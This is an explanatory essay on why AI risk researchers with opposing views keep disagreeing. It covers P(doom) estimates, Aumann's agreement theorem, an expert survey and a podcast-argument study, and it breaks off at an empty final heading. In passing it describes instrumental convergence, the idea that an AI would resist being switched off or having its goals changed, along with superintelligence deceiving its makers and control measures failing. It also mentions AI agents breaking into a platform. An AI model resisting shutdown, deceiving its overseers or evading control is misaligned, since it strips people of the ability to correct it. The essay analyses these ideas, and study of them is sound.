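# How AI risk researchers with opposing views understand and engage one another, and which of their debates remain unfinished

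## The camps and the puzzle of lasting disagreement

People who build, study or criticise artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Some expect it to kill everyone. Others regard that fear as a distraction from harm that AI already does, or as an excuse for holding back a technology that will save lives. The dispute is decades old, but it reached the wider public in 2023, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute coordinated an open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts at least one new burst of alarm every year since. Two events set off the burst of September 2026. Agents run by the AI company OpenAI had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned publicly, warning that AI could "kill us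 all by the end of the decade."

All sides use a few common terms. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. P(doom), a half-joking label, is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ, so two people who predict AGI may be predicting different things. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all such work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, and also refers to research on how to do this.

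### Five camps in late 2026

The participants fall into five loose camps. Nobody signs up for one, and some people fit none of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers using current techniques could not choose what a superintelligence ends up wanting, and that humanity would almost certainly die out as the AI pursued its own aims. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes their thesis as the claim that, by default, people will lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. Soares compares himself to someone watching an amateur play chess against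 Magnus Carlsen, who is sure Carlsen will win but not which piece will deliver checkmate. He does not think catastrophe is inevitable, because governments could still forbid the building of superhuman AI.

Most people who work on AI safety are less sure. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, described them, himself included, as "uncertain and confused". Many of them think the risk is serious but manageable, and expect its size to depend on what developers and governments do next. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is one of them. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling and says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. Even so, by September he was telling CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), "We need to slow down." Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research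 Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano and Soares would both slow the companies down, but they disagree about whether anyone could then build a superintelligence safely with methods now in sight.

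Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, see AI as a normal technology. The phrase is easy to misread, because *AI as Normal Technology*, the April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that gave the camp its name, counts electricity and the internet as normal too. They argue that how fast AI can transform society depends more on how slowly people and organisations change than on what the newest model can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) add that alignment is only one defence among many and that resilience, the capacity of institutions to absorb shocks, is the most neglected. Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI systems that improve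 AI systems.

AI ethics researchers start from harm that people suffer now. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, have written about biased systems, exploited data workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They hold those companies responsible for what their products do, and argue that talk of runaway machine minds lets the companies escape that responsibility while advertising the products' power. Sinha, who writes on technology policy, similarly argues that the vocabulary of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails regulation, whether the speaker is frightened or excited.

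The fifth camp wants faster development. Prospect, a British magazine, describes the camp's reasoning in terms its members would recognise: AI will save lives, so people owe it to future generations to speed up the research. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has gone further and said that deaths AI would have prevented, had it not been delayed, are a form of murder. Ege Erdil and the other founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, hold a milder version of this view. In an essay reposted with a reader's comments as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, they complain that critics accuse them of destroying the world but offer no standard argument that anyone could answer.

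Kapoor and colleagues classify people differently, by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. This puts many AI chief executives in the same group as some of the industry's fiercest critics, since both expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. The psychologist Steven Pinker fits neither classification well. He has doubted extinction scenarios since 2018 but does not belong to any of the research communities above.

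### What a P(doom) figure measures

A P(doom) figure means little until its owner states the outcome and the date. One group of people can show how much hangs on this. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, about several AI disasters. "Catastrophe" in the tournament meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. These were their median answers, most of which appear in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*:

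| Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.38% |

The largest figure is about 21,000 times the smallest, yet the same group could give both without anyone changing their mind. These forecasters also more than quadrupled their extinction estimate for 2100 when asked to suppose that AGI or something comparably transformative arrives by 2070. AI experts in the tournament gave much higher figures. The forecasts are four years old and are a poor guide to what these people would answer today, but estimates still depend on which outcome and date a question specifies.

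Wording matters in surveys too. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which covers more than extinction alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

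### Why the disagreement needs explaining

Differences in definition explain some of the spread in estimates, but probably not most of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from named people, which range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose estimates on that list are 10–20% and 20%, at least a thousand times his. The difference between "extinction" and "disempowerment" can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

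The lasting disagreement among AI risk researchers is puzzling because differences in taste or information don't easily explain it. The question is factual, much of the evidence is public, and the researchers have read and answered one another for years. Each of them also knows that informed, intelligent people hold the opposite view, which ought to count as evidence in itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines this puzzle through a survey of 111 experts.

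A theorem in the mathematician Robert Aumann's 1976 paper *Agreeing to Disagree* makes lasting disagreement more puzzling. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities, known as a common prior, then receive different private information and correctly revise their estimates of some event. Suppose also that the revised estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann proved that the two estimates must then be equal.

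An example shows how exchanging numbers alone can do this. Anna and Ben both know that 40 of 80 AI systems are dangerous. Someone picks one of the 80 at random. Anna runs a test that is right 90% of the time, and it flags the system as dangerous. Across all 80 systems, her test would flag 36 dangerous ones and 4 safe ones, so she estimates the chance that this one is dangerous at 36 out of 40, or 90%. Ben runs a weaker test, which is right 75% of the time, and it clears the system. His test would clear 10 dangerous systems and 30 safe ones, so his estimate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

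They tell each other only their estimates, 90% and 25%. Each knows how the other's test works, so each can infer the result behind the number. If the tests make their errors independently, 9 dangerous systems and 3 safe ones would fail Anna's test and pass Ben's. Both now say 9 out of 12, or 75%, which is well above the midpoint of their first estimates because Anna had the better test.

Real exchanges are seldom this simple, and a person's estimate may reveal only part of the evidence behind it. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, with finitely many possibilities, two such people who keep announcing their revised estimates will eventually agree. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, later showed that the number of messages they need for approximate agreement depends on how close they want to come and does not grow with how much they know, so lack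 of time is a poor explanation for decades of dispute.

### Which assumptions fail

The theorem is correct, so at least one of its assumptions must be false for the people in this dispute. Three of the assumptions look doubtful.

The assumption of common priors fails most clearly. Suppose Ben believes from the start that only one system in a hundred is dangerous. Together, the two test results triple the odds of danger for either reader. Anna moves from odds of 1:1 to 3:1, which is 75%. Ben moves from odds of 1:99 to 3:99, which is about 3%. They have shared all their evidence and made no arithmetic mistakes, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about 25. Something similar happens when one researcher treats superintelligence as a new species and another treats it as the next electricity. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their "worldview and priors about AI progress" shape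 which questions they study. However, the economist Robin Hanson has argued that people who learn that their prior came from an accident of training or temperament have a reason to doubt it, so having different priors does not automatically excuse both parties from revising their views.

Researchers also lack common knowledge of each other's estimates for a more mundane reason, which is that people repeat the numbers without their conditions. In November 2026, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%. At a lecture series in Toronto he had put it near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, apparently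 opens with the same estimate, but omits the three-year limit and replaces "takeover" with a 50% chance that things end "disastrously" if developers press ahead at full speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a year older, lists Christiano at 46% without giving a date or an outcome. Christiano told Patel that a hypothetical risk had become a severe one within 6 to 12 months, yet a reader who compared the 46% with the recent 10% might conclude that he had become less worried.

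Hinton's figures also vary between sources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts his estimate at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it at 50%. Hinton has given both kinds of answer. His own impression is above 50%, but he quotes the lower range after allowing for colleagues who think the danger is smaller. This is roughly the adjustment one would expect from Aumann's theorem, and few other public figures in the dispute say they make it.

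The remaining assumption is unbiased reasoning. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, Andreessen invests in such companies, and Soares leads an institute that warns about them. None of this shows that any of them reasons badly; Soares, for one, stopped paying into his retirement account about a decade ago. But the theorem also requires each person to be sure that the other reasons honestly. If Ben suspects that Anna's 90% reflects her salary or her social circle, he will discount it, even if he is wrong. Such suspicion is common. Amodei complains of people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way", and *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* advises readers to look for the motives behind each camp's choice of words.

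### Misunderstanding, real disagreement and dropped debates

At least three situations can leave two people still giving different answers. They look the same from outside, but they call for different remedies.

In a misunderstanding, one person is wrong about what the other believes or means. A critic who attacks Narayanan and Kapoor for thinking AI unimportant has misread "normal", and an explanation should end the dispute. In a real disagreement, each side can state the other's position in terms the other accepts, and they still differ. More explanation will not help, although new evidence might. A dropped debate ended before anyone could tell which of the two it was, because one party got tired, attention shifted to other news, or someone never replied. The yearly bursts of alarm that Sinha counts are dropped debates, since each begins with an incident or an open letter and fades without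 anyone establishing who was right.

The situations can also mix, as they currently do with Pinker and Alexander. Alexander has put the probability that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and in the autumn of 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. The exchange would have been a dropped debate if he had stopped there, but in November he published a long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), so the argument continues in writing. Readers will be able to tell how much of it is misunderstanding only if each man recognises his own view in the other's account.

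A debate counts as unfinished when the parties understand the question the same way but answer it differently, and some argument or evidence they consider relevant is still outstanding. This includes debates they abandoned long ago. They can finish a debate by agreeing on an answer, or by agreeing that their remaining difference comes from values or starting assumptions that nothing foreseeable would change.

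Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, recently discussed their views but did not resolve their main disagreement. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, had expected a debate but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought, including that the world needs a better plan than it has. They disagreed mainly about how likely AI progress is to accelerate so sharply before 2029 that it produces systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both accept that this gap is modest, and whether the acceleration happens should be clear by 2029.

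## Unfamiliar concepts and unstated premises

AI researchers misunderstand one another for at least two ordinary reasons. A researcher may never have encountered the other side's arguments, or may have heard them without a premise that the speaker thought too obvious to mention.

### How well AI experts know the case for concern

Severin Field tried to measure unfamiliarity in the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 people took part, a response rate of about 10%. Two-thirds of those who gave an occupation were academics and a sixth worked in industry. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety research and four from ordinary machine learning, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". These were the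 results for the safety terms:

| Concept | Meaning | Had at most heard of it | Knew it fairly well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | How people can supervise AI that is more capable than they are | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Why AI systems with different goals would seek the same means | 63% | 21% |
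| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is the most important unfamiliar concept in this debate, because much of the case for existential risk depends on it. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal, from curing a disease to making paperclips, would be more likely to achieve it if it kept running, gathered resources and stopped people from changing the goal. The AI could therefore resist being switched off even if nobody had given it a survival instinct. A critic who objects that machines have no survival instinct may never have come across this argument.

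The survey's abstract understates how many experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the concept, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or better. In all, 37% knew at least a little about it, and some of the other 63% had heard of it but knew nothing more about it.

People who don't know a term may still work in the field it comes from, or hold the view it describes. Among the same experts, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard way to represent how variables depend on one another. About 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the name for this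 idea.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

The respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements. Field based these on the main objections to AI safety work, which he used a language model to pick out from 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had held with AI experts. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. That is a higher bar than matching people across most intellectual work, so "too far away" in the first statement means something different than it would in many other surveys. (*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* later dealt with the same difficulty by defining "strong AGI" in their joint statement.) The three right-hand columns give average answers, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

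| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
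| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

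Respondents who expect AIs to remain tools also tend to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposing "uncontrollable agent" view combines the belief that AIs will develop drives with concern about catastrophe. These views also correlate with whether people want AGI to be built. Respondents who thought that nobody should ever build it averaged 1.8 on the off-switch statement, while those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4.

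Many people fall between these clusters of answers, though. The average academic answered close to the midpoint both on whether AIs will remain tools and on whether they will develop drives. At least 20% of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated, since the shares agreeing with each statement add up to 120%. The two views are consistent, because someone can think a danger is real and still find the warnings exaggerated. Industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated, but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

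### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Field found that people who knew the safety terms were more worried about AI risk, and suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

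The difference was starker on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well thought so, compared with 41% of everyone else. But the familiar group was small, probably about 26 people, and it probably included most of the safety researchers. Only about eight safety researchers took part, judging by the reported percentages, or seven, judging by the averages in the table above. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Their average of 1.29 on the off-switch statement means that none of the seven agreed with it. If all seven were in the familiar group, then about a fifth of the others in that group agreed. That is still well below 41%, but it is based on fewer than 20 people.

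Even a strong correlation between knowing the concepts and worrying about AI risk would not show that one causes the other. Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worry, or people who already worry might seek out the literature. A job, a fellowship or a circle of friends might instead give people both the vocabulary and the concern.

One part of the survey could help separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: an account of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but the shifts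 were too small to distinguish from chance.

This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics need only a good explanation. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. People also learn little about a field from five minutes with an excerpt. But some respondents had clearly understood what they read and rejected it, including one who complained that a passage extrapolated "naively" from a set of data points. It isn't clear that more explanation would help that person. In an earlier eight-week study of forecasters and experts, opponents could summarise each other's arguments and still disagreed.

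The safety researchers had gaps in their knowledge too. They knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning, particularly its harder concepts. An engineer who finds their scenarios detached from how AI systems work may be noticing a real gap, but a group of seven or eight people is too small to show how large it is.

### A premise about distant dangers

People can also know each other's conclusions and still misread the reasoning behind them. AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers how much public concern about AI came from misunderstandings of their field. Grace (2017) reported that most of the 118 who answered thought it came largely from misunderstandings, and 74 described the ones they had in mind. A common complaint was that worried people overrated the AI of the day, which could handle only precisely specified problems. Grace, who was worried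 herself, took this seriously and tentatively concluded that general AI was further off than she had thought.

But Grace also suspected that some of the researchers had misdiagnosed the dispute. Suppose a worried person thinks that dangerous AI is 40 years away and that preparing for it will take nearly as long. A critic assumes that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives. The critic therefore infers that the worried person expects dangerous AI within a few years, and explains why that is unrealistic. The two may agree about the date, but they disagree about when to start preparing, which neither has mentioned. Grace called this suspicion a "weak impression" and did not test it.

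The first of Field's nine statements, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about," has the same ambiguity. It combines a forecast with a view about which dangers deserve attention, so a person could reject it for either of two unrelated reasons.

Grace's suggestion describes the debate of 2017 better than that of 2026. Many worried people now expect dangerous AI soon, as Christiano's 10% for the coming year shows, so critics who attribute short timelines to them are often right. Some critics also expect powerful AI soon but aren't worried. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, Yann LeCun thinks that human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years, probably through designs unlike today's language models, and that engineers will make it safe with built-in guardrails. Assuming that he is calm because he thinks AI is far away would be the reverse of the mistake Grace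 described.

### Reconstructing what speakers leave out

An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for enthymemes in the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose host interviews scientists, executives and other public figures, often for two or three hours. The version revised in September 2026 covers 493 episodes.

They sort premises into five types. A factual premise is a claim that something is or was the case, given without a reason. A forecast is the same kind of claim about the future. A causal premise links a cause to an effect, a definitional premise specifies what a term covers, and an evaluative premise is a claim that something is good or bad.

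Language models did most of the analysis. They summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, identified the guest's conclusions, and listed the premises behind each one, adding any unstated premise that the conclusion needed. They sorted the conclusions by topic and labelled them optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Then they compared every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and listed where their premises conflicted. A conflict that did not depend on any earlier conflict counted as a root of the disagreement. At most stages two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, worked separately, and a third compared their answers and produced the final version.

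### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Fridman interviewed LeCun in March 2024 and Roman Yampolskiy that June. Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe close to 100%. The 2025 version of the study sets out both men's arguments in full.

LeCun's argument has twelve premises. He argues that AGI will arrive gradually because it will need advances in several abilities, including memory, reasoning and planning. He also holds that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that designers can control how an AI behaves. As AI grows more capable, he says, society will keep improving its guardrails, just as decades of small improvements made jet engines safe. He concludes that the catastrophe scenarios are implausible because they assume that an uncontrollable superintelligence will appear suddenly. The models added four premises that he had left unstated: that a gradual arrival leaves time for safety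 measures, that AI safety will develop as the safety of other complex technologies did, that the catastrophe scenarios assume intelligence leads to domination, and that scenarios built on false assumptions are implausible.

Yampolskiy's argument has 31 premises. According to these, superintelligence could destroy humanity, cause extreme suffering or leave people without a purpose, and nobody can control it. A single failure could be irreversible, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness among endless possibilities. Developers train modern AI rather than design it directly. They poorly understand the training process and discover some of the AI's abilities only after releasing it. A superintelligence could deceive its makers, and no test could rule this out. Because people disagree about ethics, nobody can align AI with the values of all humanity. Only a pause in development would prevent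 catastrophe, and a worldwide pause is not feasible. Yampolskiy left seven premises unstated. Five of them are moral judgements, such as that destroying humanity would be bad.

The 2025 version allowed only one root conflict for each pair of researchers, and for LeCun and Yampolskiy the models' answer was the conflict over control. LeCun holds that design can control an AI's behaviour, while Yampolskiy holds that controlling superintelligence is impossible. Their views on guardrails, testing and regulation follow from this disagreement. The revised version lists seven conflicts between the two men, three of them as root conflicts.

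Yampolskiy lost nothing by leaving out the premise that the destruction of humanity would be bad, since LeCun surely agrees. LeCun's unstated comparison of AI with earlier technologies matters much more. Engineers made jet engines safe partly by studying the ones that failed. If Yampolskiy is right that one failure of a superintelligence could be irreversible, nobody may get the chance to study it, and the comparison fails. To reach the real disagreement quickly, an interviewer could have asked LeCun about this premise.

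There is also a probable misunderstanding between the two. LeCun rejects the catastrophe scenarios because they assume that advanced AI will arrive suddenly and have a built-in urge to dominate. Neither assumption is among Yampolskiy's 31 premises. LeCun could be right on both points without refuting Yampolskiy's argument, which depends on control being impossible. LeCun spoke three months earlier, though, and was answering other people.

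The interviews expose some weaknesses in the reconstruction. The models labelled the conflict over control "factual", but nobody can settle it by checking yet, because both claims concern machines that nobody has built. Yampolskiy also gave a reason for his claim in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, where he compared the control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Before answering, he asked "What's the timeframe?" and Fridman suggested a hundred years, but the conclusion the models extracted includes no timeframe.

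Sorting conclusions by topic also left LeCun's fear of concentrated power out of his reconstructed argument about existential risk. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" and complains that people who want to lock AI up for security reasons make this danger worse. Yampolskiy likens the open release of advanced AI to handing out nuclear weapons. Each man therefore considers the other's preferred policy dangerous, which a comparison limited to extinction cannot show.

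### The roots of 7,477 disagreements

In the revised version, 76% of conclusions rest on at least one unstated premise. According to the 2025 version, speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, along with about half of their causal and definitional ones. They stated most of their forecasts and nearly all of their factual claims. Unstated moral premises do little harm when everyone accepts them, but opponents often reject the causal ones, so leaving those unstated causes more trouble.

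For existential risk, Truong and colleagues identified the roots of disagreement in 7,477 pairs of arguments. Interpreting the results requires knowing how common each type of premise was. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy used 43 premises between them, of which 20 were factual, so a root picked at random from their premises would be factual 47% of the time. The table shows this base rate, averaged over all pairs, next to the actual share of roots.

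| Type of premise | Base rate | Share of roots, 2026 version | Share of roots, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.7% | 40.1% | 36.9% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% | 17.3% |

Causal claims and forecasts are at the root of about two-thirds of the disagreement, far more than their frequency among the premises would predict. Factual claims are the most common kind of premise but are roots only half as often as chance would predict. So the speakers seem to argue mainly about how AI works and where it is heading, and less about what has already happened. Their causal disputes include whether an AI without evolved instincts would have any motive to harm people, and whether anyone could control something much more intelligent than themselves. These disputes are close to the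 division between tools and agents in Field's survey, which is somewhat reassuring because Field used a different method and mostly different people.

The 7,477 pairs reuse only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. Truong and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs. The resulting 95% confidence intervals for the excess over the base rate are 6.4 to 16.9 percentage points for causal roots and 11.1 to 19.0 for forecasts. Both findings hold, but the small shortfall in definitional roots could be due to chance.

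The last two rows of the table should be read with more caution. Between the two versions, the share of definitional roots fell from 17.3% to 4.0%, and the share of evaluative roots rose from 1.2% to 11.1%. Definitional disputes are the easiest to resolve by explanation, and disputes over values are among the hardest to resolve, so the change affects any estimate of how much of the AI debate is misunderstanding. The 2025 version reported that the two sides had no significant disagreement about moral values. The newer figures support only the weaker claim that values are the root less often than one would expect from how often speakers rely on them. The method can detect disputes over values, since evaluative premises made up 29.6% of roots on a topic that the revised version added, whether AI companions help or harm human relationships.

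### How far to trust the method

Two human reviewers independently examined 200 of the arguments the models reconstructed. They found no invented content and accepted 196 without reservation, which supports the models' extraction of premises. The evidence for the later search for conflicts and their roots is mostly agreement between models. On existential risk, two models working separately both found the same conflict 74.2% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type 84.6% of the time, so they agreed on both the conflict and its type in about 63% of cases. Models trained on similar text may share the same errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

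The method fills in unstated premises on the assumption that speakers are trying to be coherent. If a guest reasoned badly, it therefore adds a premise the guest never held. The result looks the same as if the guest had held that premise, and only the guest could say whether they did.

The choice of podcast matters too. Fridman picks the guests, about 88% of them men in the 2025 version, and they talk to him instead of to each other. Researchers may include things in their papers that they leave out of a friendly conversation. The interviews also go back to 2018. One comparison pairs the chip designer Jim Keller, in episode 70, with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in episode 475. Some of the disagreement between forecasts made that far apart may come from what happened in between.

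Finally, the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them, and Truong and colleagues do not assume that the speakers are sincere. LeCun distrusts some of the other speakers in this debate. Fortune (2026) quotes him dismissing predictions of mass unemployment with "Don't listen to CEOs", because he thinks they have an interest in making their products seem powerful. A critic could distrust LeCun for the same reason, since he was Meta's chief AI scientist when he spoke to Fridman and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). We cannot tell from his twelve premises whether they were why he came to his view.

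## Worldviews that read the same evidence differently

Two researchers can read each other closely and quote each other accurately, yet still respond to claims the other never made. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute this to differing worldviews, which they describe as bundles of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods and predictions that reinforce one another. Their exchange with the *AI 2027* forecasters is a fair test of this explanation, because the two sides were on good terms and had already debated several times.

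### Two views of advanced AI

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI, predict its future and advise on how to treat it. They argue that AI's transformative effects on society will take decades, because companies have to turn each new capability into products, people have to learn to use them, and institutions have to reorganise. In their view, AI does good or harm mainly once someone deploys it, which gives people many opportunities to intervene. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and they think that auditing, monitoring and similar controls can keep advanced AI safe even if nobody solves alignment.

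Scott Alexander and his *AI 2027* co-authors replied a few months later in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expected recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next, to begin within 2 to 10 years. They thought the resulting AI would be so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. They also doubted that control could replace alignment for long, since methods that contain a roughly human-level AI might fail against a much smarter one. Even so, they called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" because both sides support transparency rules, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

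The two sides often draw opposite lessons from the same facts. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that safety concerns limit how fast AI can learn from the real world. Alexander and his co-authors point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and conclude that current AI needs too much data, a flaw that better designs could fix. Both could be right, because a car that learned as fast as a teenager might still need years of testing before anyone trusted it.

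### Does self-improvement matter?

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. Recursive self-improvement is the main crux for Alexander and his co-authors, who noted that it was "something of a sideshow" in the April essay. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025, in a guide to their thesis on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that they had said little about self-improvement because they do not think it would lead to superintelligence. They think the main obstacles lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan gave the example of medicine, where clinical trials often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

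This exchange obscured a direct disagreement about whether a sufficiently capable AI could remove the outside obstacles. Researchers at the AI Futures Project think it could, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. They also think many of the obstacles are irrelevant, because their scenario depends mainly on adoption by governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves, which can use new models in their own research almost immediately. This would have been a better question to debate than whether self-improvement will happen, since Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that it will and still deny that it leads to superintelligence.

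They also argued over a discontinuity that neither side had predicted. The April essay predicted a gradual increase in the automation of AI research, with no "singular, discontinuous moment". Alexander and his co-authors also expect continuous growth, but they think it will become extremely fast. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is still a bad place to ski.

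### Dates and scenarios

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the *AI 2027* group often asks them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look much like 2025. The group then asks about 2035 or 2045, and considers their lack of a concrete scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such forecasting is meaningful only within the group's worldview. In their own, the future depends heavily on choices that people and institutions have yet to make.

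They have some evidence for this. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published the forecast *What 2026 looks like*. *AI as Normal Technology* calls its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast discussion. Each side can find support in this record, because Kokotajlo foresaw several years of technical progress but not what people would do with it.

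However, Alexander and his co-authors had asked only for the probability that transformative AI arrives by some date, which is simpler to give than a scenario. They got no answer, so they inferred one from the April essay's remark that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted electricity. They guessed, and said they were guessing, that Narayanan and Kapoor had 50 to 100 years in mind, and argued that people should prepare even for a danger that distant. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that "transformative AI" is too vague to date, since they doubt that people would necessarily recognise AGI even after someone had built it. But if they had given even a rough range with their own definition, both sides could have avoided arguing about a position nobody had taken.

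### Two meanings of human limits

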